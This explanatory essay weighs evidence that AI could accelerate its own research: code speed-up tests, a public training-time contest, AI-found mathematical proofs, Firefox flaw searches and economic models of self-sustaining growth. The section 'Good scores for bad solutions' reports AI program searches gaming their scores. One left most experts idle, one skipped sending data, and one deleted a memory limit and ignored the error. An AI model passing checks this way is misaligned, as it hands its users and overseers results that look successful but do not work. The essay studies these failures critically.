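### Training code that runs 52 times faster

Anthropic, which develops Claude, has tested successive models on a more direct task, speeding up the code that trains a small language model. Its report *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) says that the speed-up rose from about threefold in May 2025 to about 52-fold in April 2026, and that a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. All these figures are the company's own.

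A 52-fold speed-up leaves less than 2 per cent of the original running time. By Amdahl's law, any parts the model left alone must together have taken less than 2 per cent of that time, so it must have improved nearly everything that took a noticeable amount of time.

On the other hand, if a skilled person can make the code four times as fast within a working day, the original was far from its limit. Experts have already spent years improving an AI company's real training code, so a model that speeds up the test code 52-fold should achieve much less there. We also don't know how much a person could speed up the test code in a month. If a person could reach about 50-fold, the AI's advantage is that it works faster. If experts get stuck at tenfold no matter how long they work, that would be good evidence that different things are easy for the AI than for people.

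Because each model starts from the same slow code, the gains that earlier models found are still available to later ones. The rising figures therefore show how much further newer models can get, but not whether easy gains are running out. Testing that would require a task in which each improvement is kept and the next one has to beat it.

### A contest with a running record

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest of that kind. Entrants race to train a small language model to a fixed level of performance on eight GPUs of the same type. They publish their code, so each record becomes the starting point for the next. The project's list of records includes the following times.

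| Date | Record in minutes | Speed-up since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Late May 2024 | 45 | – |
| Early October 2024 | 24.9 | 1.8 times |
| Mid-November 2024 | 5.0 | 5.0 times |
| Mid-January 2025 | 3.0 | 1.7 times |
| Late May 2025 | 3.0 | About 1.0 |
| Late October 2025 | 2.3 | 1.3 times |

The record improved 15-fold in less than eight months, then only about 1.3-fold in the next nine. The easy gains appear to have run out quickly. Training a small language model was already a popular subject in May 2024, yet entrants found most of this period's gains within a few months of starting to compete on this particular task.

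The list doesn't record how much effort people put in, so we can't use it to work out how many improvements they found per unit of effort. The record hardly moved between January and May 2025, but by the end of October it had fallen by more than a fifth. We wouldn't expect progress to pick up again like that if the easy improvements had simply run out. More people may have joined in, or new tools may have created new opportunities. Some records came largely from installing a newer version of PyTorch, the software library that entrants use.

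People made most of these improvements, so the slowdown doesn't tell us whether an AI with different strengths would have slowed down too. Researchers could test this by giving an AI the record-holding code from a quiet period, such as May 2025, and a fixed amount of computing, then measuring how much it improved the code. They would have to use a model trained before the later records appeared, or it might remember them.

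### Good scores for bad solutions

A search can also raise its score without solving the problem. When Cheng and colleagues first ran the load-balancing search, one program achieved excellent balance by giving 97 per cent of the experts no work. They then required at least one copy of every expert. In the data-transfer problem, a program cut costs by 90 per cent by failing to send some of the data. Another deleted the variable that held a GPU's memory limit and ignored the resulting error. The researchers could reduce such failures by letting the AI edit only a small part of each program, but that also limited how different its solutions could be.

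These tricks are fairly easy to spot by reading the code. Overfitting is harder to notice because the program works on the cases used to develop it and only does worse on new ones. When Cheng and colleagues tested methods for using cheap machines against a single pattern of when those machines were available, the resulting method did worse on other patterns. Too much detail in the feedback can have a similar effect. Savings were 13.0 per cent when the AI was told about its five worst cases, 10.2 per cent when it saw a breakdown of every case, and 7.7 per cent when it saw only the overall result.

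AutoTTS also shows signs of overfitting. With the largest model and the more generous setting, its accuracy on the problems used for the search was 85.8 per cent, compared with 80.4 per cent for the 2023 method. On the next year's problems, it scored 75.8 per cent and the older method 76.7. The overfitting was worse in an earlier design, in which the AI could set up to ten separate numbers in each rule. The AI found rules that stopped attempts very early, which used 84 per cent fewer tokens than the final design but lowered average accuracy from 53.1 to 49.0 per cent. Zheng and colleagues dealt with this by making all the numbers depend on a single setting.

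An improvement that works on new cases of the same size may still fail on larger ones. This matters most for AI training, where the benefit of some methods depends on scale and a full-size test can take weeks. Cheng and colleagues think program search suits problems where solutions can be tested reliably with little computation, not those where each test needs hours of GPU time. One of their October problems was to compress an AI model's parameters without losing accuracy. The AI's solution compressed them about as much as the existing method, but the compressed model was 14.2 per cent worse at predicting text.

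Small tests can still lead to methods that work at large scale. Muon, a method for adjusting a model's parameters during training, first set a NanoGPT record in October 2024. The Chinese company Moonshot AI later used a modified version to train Kimi K2, a model with about a trillion parameters. Although people invented Muon, it shows that a search limited to small training runs could find something valuable. Someone would then have to pay for larger runs to learn which of the search's many finds also work at that scale.

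### Engineering without acceptable research

Much AI research has no score, because part of the work is deciding which experiment would answer a question. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, the outcome was similar.

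Two projects are a very small sample, and people who have already answered a question may be hard to convince that a different answer is good. But the models were recent, from the same year as Anthropic's 52-fold result. An agent working on the speed tasks could time every change and discard the ones that didn't help, whereas in these two projects it had to judge for itself whether its experiments answered the question. The people who knew the subject best did not accept its answers.

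## Observed runs of AI systems through old problems and old code

When an AI finds something people missed in a backlog they had already searched, how much we learn from it depends on how hard they looked. Two large backlogs have recently become test cases: open problems in mathematics and undiscovered security flaws in widely used software.

### Lost answers, new proofs and near misses

The mathematician Paul Erdős, who died in 1996, posed many hundreds of problems, and other people's solutions are scattered across decades of papers. In 2023 Thomas Bloom started a website to keep track of the problems. By September 2026 it listed 1,217, 652 of them unsolved, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026).

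On this website, "open" only means that Bloom doesn't know of a solution. In 2025 the mathematician Sawhney asked ChatGPT about an open problem, and it pointed him to a published solution. He and Mark Sellke, a mathematician on leave at OpenAI, then used it to find lost solutions to nine more problems and partial solutions to 11, as Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* reports. In October an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved problems. Bloom called this "a dramatic misinterpretation", according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, and the manager deleted his post.

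People had already found these ten answers and then lost track of them, so the answers aren't easy discoveries that everyone had missed. They do show how useful breadth can be. A system that searches papers by meaning might also have connected filter hashing with Yao's conjecture.

Over the following months, AI tools helped reclassify about 100 Erdős problems as solved, according to Scientific American, as quoted by Human Progress. Most of this help was literature search. In many other cases, language models combined known theorems, often in conversation with a mathematician. In at least two cases, a model produced an original and valid proof with little human input.

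Problem 728 was an early success of this last kind. Tao wrote that AI had solved it more or less autonomously, after some feedback on a first attempt. He knew of no earlier solution, although people found similar results with similar proofs. For most problems AI had apparently solved before then, somebody later found a solution in the literature.

A proof can also be valid without solving the intended problem. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes a run in which Tsoukalas and colleagues gave an AI agent all 353 statements from Erdős problems that volunteers had by then translated into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. The agent settled nine statements, or 2.5 per cent, which came from seven problems. It unambiguously resolved four of those problems. Two remain open because the agent settled only some of the parts or a variant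 of the question. Whether it resolved the seventh depends on what Erdős meant by "density".

### How hard people had looked

Most of the problems the AI systems solved had received little attention. According to The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdos problem*, Tao points out that Erdős problems vary in difficulty by several orders of magnitude and that nobody had seriously studied many of the easier ones. A problem could therefore stay open for 50 years even if few people had tried to solve it. The same was true of multiplication before Karatsuba.

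Bloom and Adamczewski similarly write that many of the problems AI had solved were obscure and that mathematicians had forgotten them until the website made them popular. They add that the solutions were straightforward modifications of well-known techniques. In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), Tao calls current models "very good at scouring big lists of problems for low-hanging fruit", a tedious job that people don't want to do. The models' advantage here is that they can keep doing this work at low cost, and the problems would probably have been easy for a specialist who spent a few weeks on each.

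Three of the problems AI solved, numbers 90, 146 and 183, were famous in their fields and the subject of many papers, so neglect can't explain why people had not solved them. Bloom calls these solutions a watershed. Number 90, the unit distance conjecture, concerns how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. An OpenAI model disproved it in May 2026.

### Sixty-eight problems chosen in advance

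Tao complained in a 2026 lecture that companies announce successes and not failures, and often don't disclose the cost or how much people helped. We therefore can't work out how often AI succeeds from announced solutions. To measure that, Bloom chose 68 open problems in August 2026, about a tenth of those left, and Epoch AI gave each model one attempt at each problem. Bloom picked the most interesting and difficult ones, and included only problems whose solution by a human would merit a paper in a high-level journal. He estimated that AI had previously solved only three to five problems of this calibre.

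Each attempt could cost up to $300 and last up to 72 hours. The models worked without human help or internet access but had an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers. They had to prove or disprove each statement in Lean. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems. The other four models, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5, solved none.

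The two successful attempts cost $218 and $247, but the whole run cost roughly $20,000, or about $10,000 per solution. Counting only the successful attempts would make the solutions look more than 40 times cheaper. thezvi reports in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that when OpenAI announced ten mathematical results in August, it put the total token cost of finding them at about $2,000. That is $200 per result, close to the cost of Astra's two successes, so the figure probably leaves out failures.

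Adamczewski and Bloom then made further attempts with Astra, some with larger budgets or a different set-up. These don't count towards its score, but they show which problems it could solve repeatedly. The table includes the attempts from the main run.

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
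| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Together, these attempts cost more than $220,000, about 11 times as much as the main run, and raised the number of solved problems from two to five. Astra also made 172 attempts at 56 of the other problems and solved none of them. It seems to have already solved most of the problems on the list that it could easily solve within these budgets.

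The scores may understate what the models could do, because writing a proof in Lean can take far more work than finding it. OpenAI's solution to the unit distance problem took 18 pages in ordinary language. A later Lean version was 1.2 million lines long, mainly because it had to build up a deep result missing from the standard library.

### The oldest problem on the list

Problem 1 dates from 1931, when Erdős was 18. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which every selection has a different total. The powers of two work. For example, the 16 selections from 1, 2, 4 and 8, including the empty one, give 16 different totals. But 3, 5, 6 and 7 also work, and their largest number is 7 instead of 8. Erdős asked how small the largest number in a set of n numbers can be, and conjectured that it cannot fall below some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ.

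The best construction people had found brought the largest number down to about 22 per cent of 2ⁿ. Astra proved that suitable sets can bring it below any positive fraction of 2ⁿ, so the conjecture is false. The proof uses linear algebra, and Bloom has since restated it using lattices (regular grids of points), which he finds more natural.

Problem 74 is about networks in which every small part is nearly two-colourable, meaning that after you remove a few links, two colours are enough to give linked points different colours. Erdős and two colleagues suspected that such a network could still need infinitely many colours, however few links had to be removed. Astra proved that three colours are always enough if the number of links to remove grows slowly enough with the size of the part. Adamczewski and Bloom describe the argument as elementary. After a first look, they thought the six successful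 attempts contained three distinct arguments.

These two results are much better evidence for the claim than the results on the obscure problems. People had worked on problem 1 for decades, and an AI disproved Erdős's suspicion about problem 74 in every attempt, using more than one approach. Experts had expected the opposite answer to both problems, which may have led them to put their effort into proofs that could not exist. The benchmark accepted a proof or a disproof, so the models had good reason to try both.

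But the results don't show whether Astra reasons differently or just works faster. Nobody told human specialists that the conjectures were false and then gave them a few months to find out why. Kauers and Moosbauer in effect had a similar chance after AlphaTensor. An AI company could test this by announcing its answers to a few problems and holding back the proofs for a while. If specialists reproduced most of the results quickly, misplaced confidence in the conjectures would explain much of the delay in disproving them.

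### Seven hundred and twenty-two manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. The manuscripts form 372 groups of related results, and OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. That suggests a rough success rate of 9 per cent. The figure is imprecise because a group isn't the same as a problem and OpenAI published only the results it judged significant.

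The average result took about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. According to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland replied that people should treat such claims as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can replicate the results.

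According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), some mathematicians also suggest that the model itself posed some of the questions, because they doubt that anyone at OpenAI would have thought of ones so specialised or so contrary to what experts believed. If so, those results are poor evidence about what people had missed, because nobody had been trying to answer those questions.

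About 42 per cent of the main results came with a Lean proof. Within a day of releasing the 722 manuscripts, OpenAI withdrew three because of a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). It also revised 14 others to correct proofs, statements, assumptions or citations (Mint, *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*). These 17 are 2.4 per cent of the manuscripts. The true share with faults is probably much higher, because few people had read most of them. Sutherland expects most to be right or repairable, but also expects errors, perhaps serious ones, among the proofs without a Lean version.

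People still need to read proofs that pass Lean's checks. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the solution's Lean code doesn't match the argument in the paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs.

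Many of the October papers are also hard to follow. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician says a senior colleague tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. If specialists can't extract the idea from a proof, they can't easily apply that idea to other problems, and the gain is limited to the problem already solved.

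### Claims about algorithms themselves

Some of OpenAI's results concern algorithms directly. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) quotes a summary that lists faster methods for multiplying large matrices and large whole numbers. For matrices it gives the figure 2.25, which is apparently the new value of an exponent that was previously about 2.37. For matrices with 10,000 rows, that would cut the number of steps by a factor of about three, ignoring constant factors. The summary doesn't describe either method as practical, so programs won't become faster soon.

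The manuscripts also include a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. If the proof is correct and P ≠ NP, as nearly everyone believes, then several well-known fast approximation algorithms are already as good as any fast algorithm can be. An AI can save others from searching for some improvements by proving that they don't exist.

On 26 October OpenAI claimed a result that would have the opposite effect. According to Inc. Russia, the company says its model found an algorithm that counts all the solutions to a 3-SAT problem in less than exponential time. 3-SAT is a version of the satisfiability problem in which each condition involves at most three variables. If the claim is correct, it disproves the exponential time hypothesis, which holds that the time any algorithm needs to solve 3-SAT in the worst case grows exponentially with the number of variables.

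With 100 variables, 2ⁿ is about a million trillion trillion steps, while 2^√n is 1,024. These figures only illustrate how much slower-than-exponential growth could matter. Many functions grow more slowly than exponentially, and the claimed algorithm may be far slower than 2^√n. Its constant factors could also be so large that nobody would ever run it.

OpenAI has released the proof and a Lean version. Three specialists will coordinate the checking, including Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who helped develop the hypothesis in 1999. Hundreds of papers rely on the hypothesis, so if the result holds, it will be the best example so far of a major algorithmic improvement where researchers had long assumed none existed. They had good reason to look for one, since a much faster way to solve such problems would be very useful.

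### Why each new software flaw costs more

The backlog of software flaws is much larger than that of famous mathematical problems, and people have used machines to search for flaws for decades. One of the main tools is the fuzzer, a program that runs other software on huge numbers of partly random inputs and records any failures. In *Fuzzing*, Marcel Böhme and Brandon Falk (2020) measured how the number of flaws found depends on the number of machines. Their tests covered almost 300 open-source programs and took more than four years of processor time.

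A fuzzer with twice as many machines finds the same flaws in half the time, but it needs exponentially more machines to find linearly more new flaws in a fixed time.

Suppose a machine tests a million inputs a day. One input in 1,000 exposes the first flaw, one in 2,000 the second, one in 4,000 the third, and so on. One machine will find about 11 flaws in a day. Two machines will find about 12, because doubling the tests makes each flaw as likely to be found as the previous flaw was with one machine. Four machines will find about 13, and 1,024 machines will find about 21.

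This pattern matches Cotton-Barratt's logarithmic returns, and it holds for a single kind of searcher. A flaw that a fuzzer hits once in a billion tries might be obvious to someone who reads the right page of code. If an AI reader had an even chance of noticing each flaw, however rarely random inputs exposed it, it would find about half of the next ten in one pass, while the fuzzer would need about a thousand times its original computing power to find all ten.

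*Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart et al., 2017) found signs of such differences among people. It studied bug-bounty programmes, in which organisations pay outsiders who report security flaws. Researchers who had already found flaws in a piece of software became less likely to find another, while newcomers kept finding flaws that earlier searchers had missed. An organisation therefore gains more by attracting new people than by relying on more work from the same ones.

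Newcomers bring more search time as well as different habits, so some of their finds may only reflect extra effort. But if everyone found the same flaws easy to spot, newcomers would mostly rediscover what earlier searchers had already reported. As in the two-searcher model, a crowd can find much more than one person working for the same total time. Copies of one AI model may not have this advantage, since they share the same habits.

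### A stronger model on the same ground

To find out whether a stronger model can find more after a weaker one has found all it can, we need successive models to search the same material. Mozilla has published two such counts for its Firefox web browser. A search with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 led to fixes for 22 security flaws in Firefox 148. Mozilla then reported in *The zero-days are numbered* (2026) that a search with an early version of Claude Mythos Preview led to fixes for 271 more in Firefox 150.

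Both searches found many flaws in Firefox, even though it had already been through years of fuzzing and expert review. The second search found 12 times as many as the first, although developers had already fixed the flaws Opus found. If the two searchers were equally able, we would expect the second to find fewer.

But the counts don't show that Opus had found all the flaws it could. Its search lasted about two weeks, and a longer one might have found many more. The searches may also have covered different amounts of code or used different amounts of computing. To separate ability from effort, Mozilla could have let Opus continue until it found almost nothing, then given the stronger model the same code and budget.

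Mozilla also wrote that an elite human researcher could have found any of the 271 flaws it had seen. If that is right, the second model's advantage was mainly that it could do expert work on far more code than the available experts could read. The judgement is a little generous to people, though, because a flaw usually looks easier to find once somebody has pointed it out.

The mathematical evidence comes closer to a fair comparison, because the five models in Epoch AI's test had the same problems and the same nominal budget. Only Astra solved any. It solved problem 74 in all six attempts and problem 126 in all four, so its two solutions are unlikely to be luck. The other four models failed on both problems, which were probably much harder for them, although each model had only one attempt at each problem.

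Progress then resumed, and by 29 October people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, many of them in OpenAI's October release, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Astra had solved only five, and most of its later attempts had produced nothing. The unreleased model therefore seems to have solved several problems that Astra had tried repeatedly without success.

OpenAI has not disclosed enough to rule out other explanations. Its model may have had more computing time per problem, and may not have had to find and formalise a proof within one limited attempt. According to thezvi, the prompt told the model to resolve the problem even if it was listed as open. AlphaEvolve did much better on one problem after its users told it that a better result was possible, so a confident prompt might account for part of the difference.

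These runs suggest that a model's failure to find more is weak evidence that little is left to find, since its successor may find another batch within weeks.

### How much carries over to algorithms

Theoretical research on algorithms is a branch of mathematics, so the mathematical results apply to it almost directly. A model that can disprove a conjecture about sets of numbers can plausibly disprove one about hash tables. The connection with practical speed is weaker, because Lean can confirm that a method needs fewer steps for very large inputs but doesn't measure how long the method takes on a real computer.

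The Erdős problems are also already written down. Adamczewski and Bloom note that their test measures the ability to solve problems, not to find them, and that finding the right question is often harder. Nobody has compiled a similar list of slow procedures that could be faster. Someone who wants to speed up a large program has to work out which part is worth changing and what the rest of the system allows.

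Finding flaws is closer to ordinary software work because the searcher has to decide where to look. Yudkowsky's example of what a codic sense would notice, a reference followed without a check, is a common flaw. A system that can notice a missing check should also notice an unnecessary one, but that ability alone would not lead it to a new method like Karatsuba's.

Counts of flaws also overstate how quickly speed-ups would add up. Fixing a flaw makes the program a little safer regardless of what else developers fix, but speed-ups can overlap, and Amdahl's law limits how much time each one saves. Still, so many flaws remained in Firefox after years of expert review that less closely watched software very likely contains plenty of easy speed-ups.

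## Economic estimates of whether the gains sustain themselves

If AI systems made the easy speed-ups that people have left in software, AI development would move faster until those speed-ups ran out. More efficient software would also let a company run more AI researchers and more experiments on the same computers. If this extra research found new improvements quickly enough, progress would keep speeding up after the easy gains were gone, but it would slow down again if the remaining improvements were too hard to find.

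Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, call a temporary acceleration in AI progress a "growth spurt". They call it "self-sustaining acceleration" only if AI systems can keep speeding up AI progress without any growth in staff, computers or other outside inputs. They think growth spurts are likely because AI will help with some parts of training more than others, and the parts it helps less will limit the overall gain (Amdahl's law). Some parts also have little room for improvement. For example, if a kernel already runs at half the speed the chip allows, its speed can at most double.

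### What makes progress speed up or slow down

Economists often describe research with a model like this one:

dS/dt = S^(1−β) × R^λ

S is the efficiency of the software, R is research effort, and dS/dt is how fast S is rising. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.6, they make it only about 1.5 times as fast, perhaps because they duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β measures how much harder improvements become as software gets better. Past discoveries use up easy improvements but can also make new ones possible, and β combines both effects.

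Dividing both sides by S gives the growth rate, S^(−β) × R^λ. If β is above zero and research effort stays the same, growth slows as software improves. With β at 1.2 and λ at 0.6, research effort has to quadruple every time efficiency doubles to keep growth steady. Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues documented this kind of pattern in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). Cunningham and colleagues summarise the paper as showing that steady growth in industries from agriculture to semiconductors has needed more and more research.

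If AI did all the research, effort could rise without anyone hiring staff or buying chips. Doubling software efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so R rises in proportion to S. The growth rate then becomes S^(λ−β), which rises with S if λ is greater than β.

The ratio λ/β, called the returns to research effort or r, is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. Growth speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1, much as Yudkowsky's chain reaction grows or dies away depending on k.

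Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson illustrate this with an example in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). One AI researcher writes a paper a month, and after two papers the software is efficient enough to run two researchers on the same chips. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, so progress is slowing down and r is about 0.63. If each doubling instead takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, r is about 1.7 and each doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before. In theory, an infinite number of doublings would then fit into eight months. In practice, physical limits would lower r at some point.

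Progress can be very fast for a while even if r is below 1. Eth and Davidson consider a case where AI takes over all AI research and the first doubling takes a month. If r is 0.7, each doubling takes 35 per cent longer than the last, but software becomes about 30 times as efficient in 300 days. Growth of that size could matter a great deal, even though it would eventually end.

### Estimates from human research

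Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast software improved with how fast research effort grew. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) did this for five fields in *Estimating Idea Production*. The table combines their ranges with the central estimates Eth and Davidson report from the same work.

| Field | Central estimate of r | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 | Not listed |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | 0.2 to 3.1 |
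| Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 | 0.5 to 3.7 |
| SAT solvers | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 |

Four of the five central estimates are above 1, but only the range for SAT solvers excludes values below 1. Computer chess, the field with the best data, has the lowest estimate.

Research effort is hard to measure, and Erdil and colleagues warn that a bad measure undermines the rest of the analysis. The simplest way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of effort. But if the number of researchers stayed constant, software would still improve, and this method would give an infinite r. The method works properly only when growth is steady. Erdil and colleagues think it overestimates r for computer chess, probably by a lot.

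Eth and Davidson measured research effort by the number of researchers. For language models, they started with an estimate that training efficiency doubles about every eight months. The cost of running a model of a given ability had been halving about every four months, though partly for reasons other than better software. They settled on six months for both. They concluded that software was probably improving faster than research effort was growing, which would put r above 1. They also pointed out that efficiency figures leave out new abilities, which they consider more important.

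They acknowledge that their best evidence from outside language models, the computer vision figures, measures the cost of training a system, while the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on the cost of using one. Counting only people could also make r look too high. AI companies have been buying computers as well as hiring, and some of the progress that these estimates credit to researchers may have come from the extra experiments those computers made possible.

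### What a burst leaves behind

Suppose a burst of easy finds makes software four times as efficient, and λ is 0.6. The same chips can then run four times as many AI researchers, which on its own makes progress about 2.3 times as fast (4^0.6).

If the finds came from the supply that ordinary research was already using, later improvements are also harder to find, which divides the growth rate by 4^β. Overall, growth falls to about 0.44 times its old rate if β is 1.2, but rises to 1.15 times that rate if β is 0.5.

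An AI that reasons differently might instead draw its improvements from a separate supply, which people would not have reached for a very long time. The improvements people were working towards would be no harder to find than before, so growth would be 2.3 times as fast whatever the value of β. The table also includes a mixed case, with one doubling from each supply.

| Source of the fourfold gain | Later growth rate if β = 1.2 (r = 0.5) | Later growth rate if β = 0.5 (r = 1.2) |
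|---|---|---|
| Common supply | 0.44 | 1.15 |
| Half from each | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Separate supply | 2.3 | 2.3 |

With r at 0.5, the extra speed from a separate supply is temporary. Once research returns to the common supply, growth slows with each further doubling, and after two more doublings it is back to its rate before the burst. Without the burst, the same two doublings would have reduced growth to 0.44 of that rate. Leftover gains therefore give research a lasting head start, but they don't turn a slowdown into an explosion unless the separate supply keeps producing.

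The estimates of r are based on human researchers. Each software improvement raises S but also uses up some of the gains those researchers can reach, and for them, the two effects are hard to tell apart. An AI that finds different things easy could get the increase in S with much less of this depletion, so the estimates may be too low for it at the start.

An r measured on the AI during its burst would be just as misleading in the other direction. In the earlier example of 1,000 improvements, the burst was nearly over by the AI's sixth unit of effort, so an estimate based on the first unit would have greatly overstated the returns to later units.

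### Whether experiments would hold AI researchers back

The model treats research effort as a single quantity, but AI research needs both thinking and computing. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 10 per cent of the computing OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to final training runs. The rest went to experiments and other training that didn't directly produce a released model. If a company with a fixed number of chips had a million AI researchers, most of them might spend their time waiting to test their ideas.

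How much this matters depends on how easily thinking can replace experiments, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. If the elasticity is high, a company short of computing can make up for it with more thought, for example by choosing experiments more carefully. Extra researchers add almost nothing without extra computing when the elasticity is close to zero.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated this elasticity for AI companies with two models and got opposite answers. In their main model, computing and labour are strong substitutes, so a shortage of computing need not stop progress from speeding up. Their alternative model, which accounts for the growing amount of computing that the largest experiments need, gives an elasticity of about zero. They had little data on research computing or wages, so we can't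 tell from their estimates which model is right.

A formula by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, falls between the two. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses it to model software progress as labour^0.55 × computing^0.45. With ten times as much labour and the same computing, progress is about 3.5 times as fast. If better software increased only the labour, r would have to be above about 1.8, rather than 1, for growth to speed up. Most of the central estimates in the table above are below that.

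Eth and Davidson think there are plausible ways around the limit. Better algorithms have in the past reduced the compute each experiment needs, so AI researchers could run more experiments on the same chips. If the number of useful experiments rose in proportion to software efficiency, the threshold for r would return to 1.

That seems reasonable for small experiments, but less so for methods that have to be tested at full size. With a fixed number of chips, the largest possible training run always takes the same amount of computing. Better algorithms make the resulting model more capable, but they don't let the company do more of these runs in a year.

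Scale-dependent innovations tighten the limit further. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a better algorithm improves AI only up to a point set by the size of the training run. AI researchers could then discover excellent methods that would be useless until the company bought more chips. But people may have found so many scale-dependent methods because they expected computing to keep growing. If that growth stopped, researchers would have more reason to look for methods that don't depend on it.

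An AI with better judgement would need fewer experiments. Cunningham and colleagues report that Anthropic compared Claude's decisions about AI research with those of human researchers. Claude models released in 2025 did better than the researchers half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did better 64 per cent of the time in April 2026. Anthropic produced these figures itself, but they concern the ability that would matter most if computing were scarce.

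#### Work that only people can do

Progress can also stall because of tasks AI can't yet do. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives a formula for this limit. If AI can do a share α of research tasks, and σ (below 1) measures how easily one task can substitute for another, then unlimited computing power can raise research capacity to at most 1/(1−α)^(1/(1−σ)) times what the human researchers could do alone.

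With σ at 0.5, automating half of the tasks can raise capacity at most fourfold. The limit rises to 100-fold with 90 per cent of tasks automated and 10,000-fold with 99 per cent. Partial automation could therefore speed up research greatly, but the speed-up would level off until AI learned to do more of the remaining tasks.

#### The value of many copies

Eth and Davidson expect that, by the time AI can do all AI research, the chips used to train a leading system could run millions of copies of it. How much more copies speed up progress depends on λ. If λ is 0.6, a thousand times as many copies make progress about 63 times as fast.

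The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam thinks the benefit would be much smaller. He argues in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that experiments show running many agents at once solves many problems sooner but does little to help them solve harder ones. He admits that he has less experimental data than he would like. His conclusion fits the finding that language models repeat their own ideas, but it matters less for collecting easy gains, because a company could give each copy a different piece of software.

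### Checks against recent AI progress

Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate whether AI progress had already become self-sustaining. They measured the ability of AI models with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7.

Their calculation covers one pass through the loop. Training efficiency and research effort had each roughly tripled every year, so they set r at 1. Past data suggest that making training 2.7 times as efficient adds about 6.5 points to a model's score. For the loop to sustain itself, those 6.5 points must make research effort about 2.7 times as large, or an increase of roughly 15 per cent for each point.

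Cunningham and colleagues then estimated how much each point had actually raised productivity. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive. In 2026, Anthropic staff said in a survey that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points works out to about 9 per cent per point, compounded. They concluded that the feedback was "not currently strong enough" to sustain itself, though it seemed to be getting stronger.

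The threshold depends heavily on how fast algorithms have been improving, which is very uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list several other estimates, and putting these into their formula gives the following results.

| Yearly gain in training efficiency | Implied r | Research gain needed for each ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (small training runs) | 0.4 | 42% |
| 2.5-fold (the largest training runs) | 0.8 | 18% |
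| 3-fold (their choice) | 1.0 | 15% |
| 10-fold (including later stages of training) | 2.1 | 7% |

With the last estimate, 9 per cent would be enough. But Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, partly because people are poor judges of their own productivity. If the true gain was twofold, each point was worth only about 4 per cent, which is too little in every row. The calculation is mainly useful for showing which numbers AI companies would have to publish to settle the question.

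Naam was more sceptical, calculating in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026) that the feedback would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. Much of his disagreement with Cunningham and colleagues could be about how much AI helps researchers. In Cunningham and colleagues' formula, a productivity gain of 1.3 to 1.6 times, instead of four times, would leave the feedback 5 to 10 times too weak.

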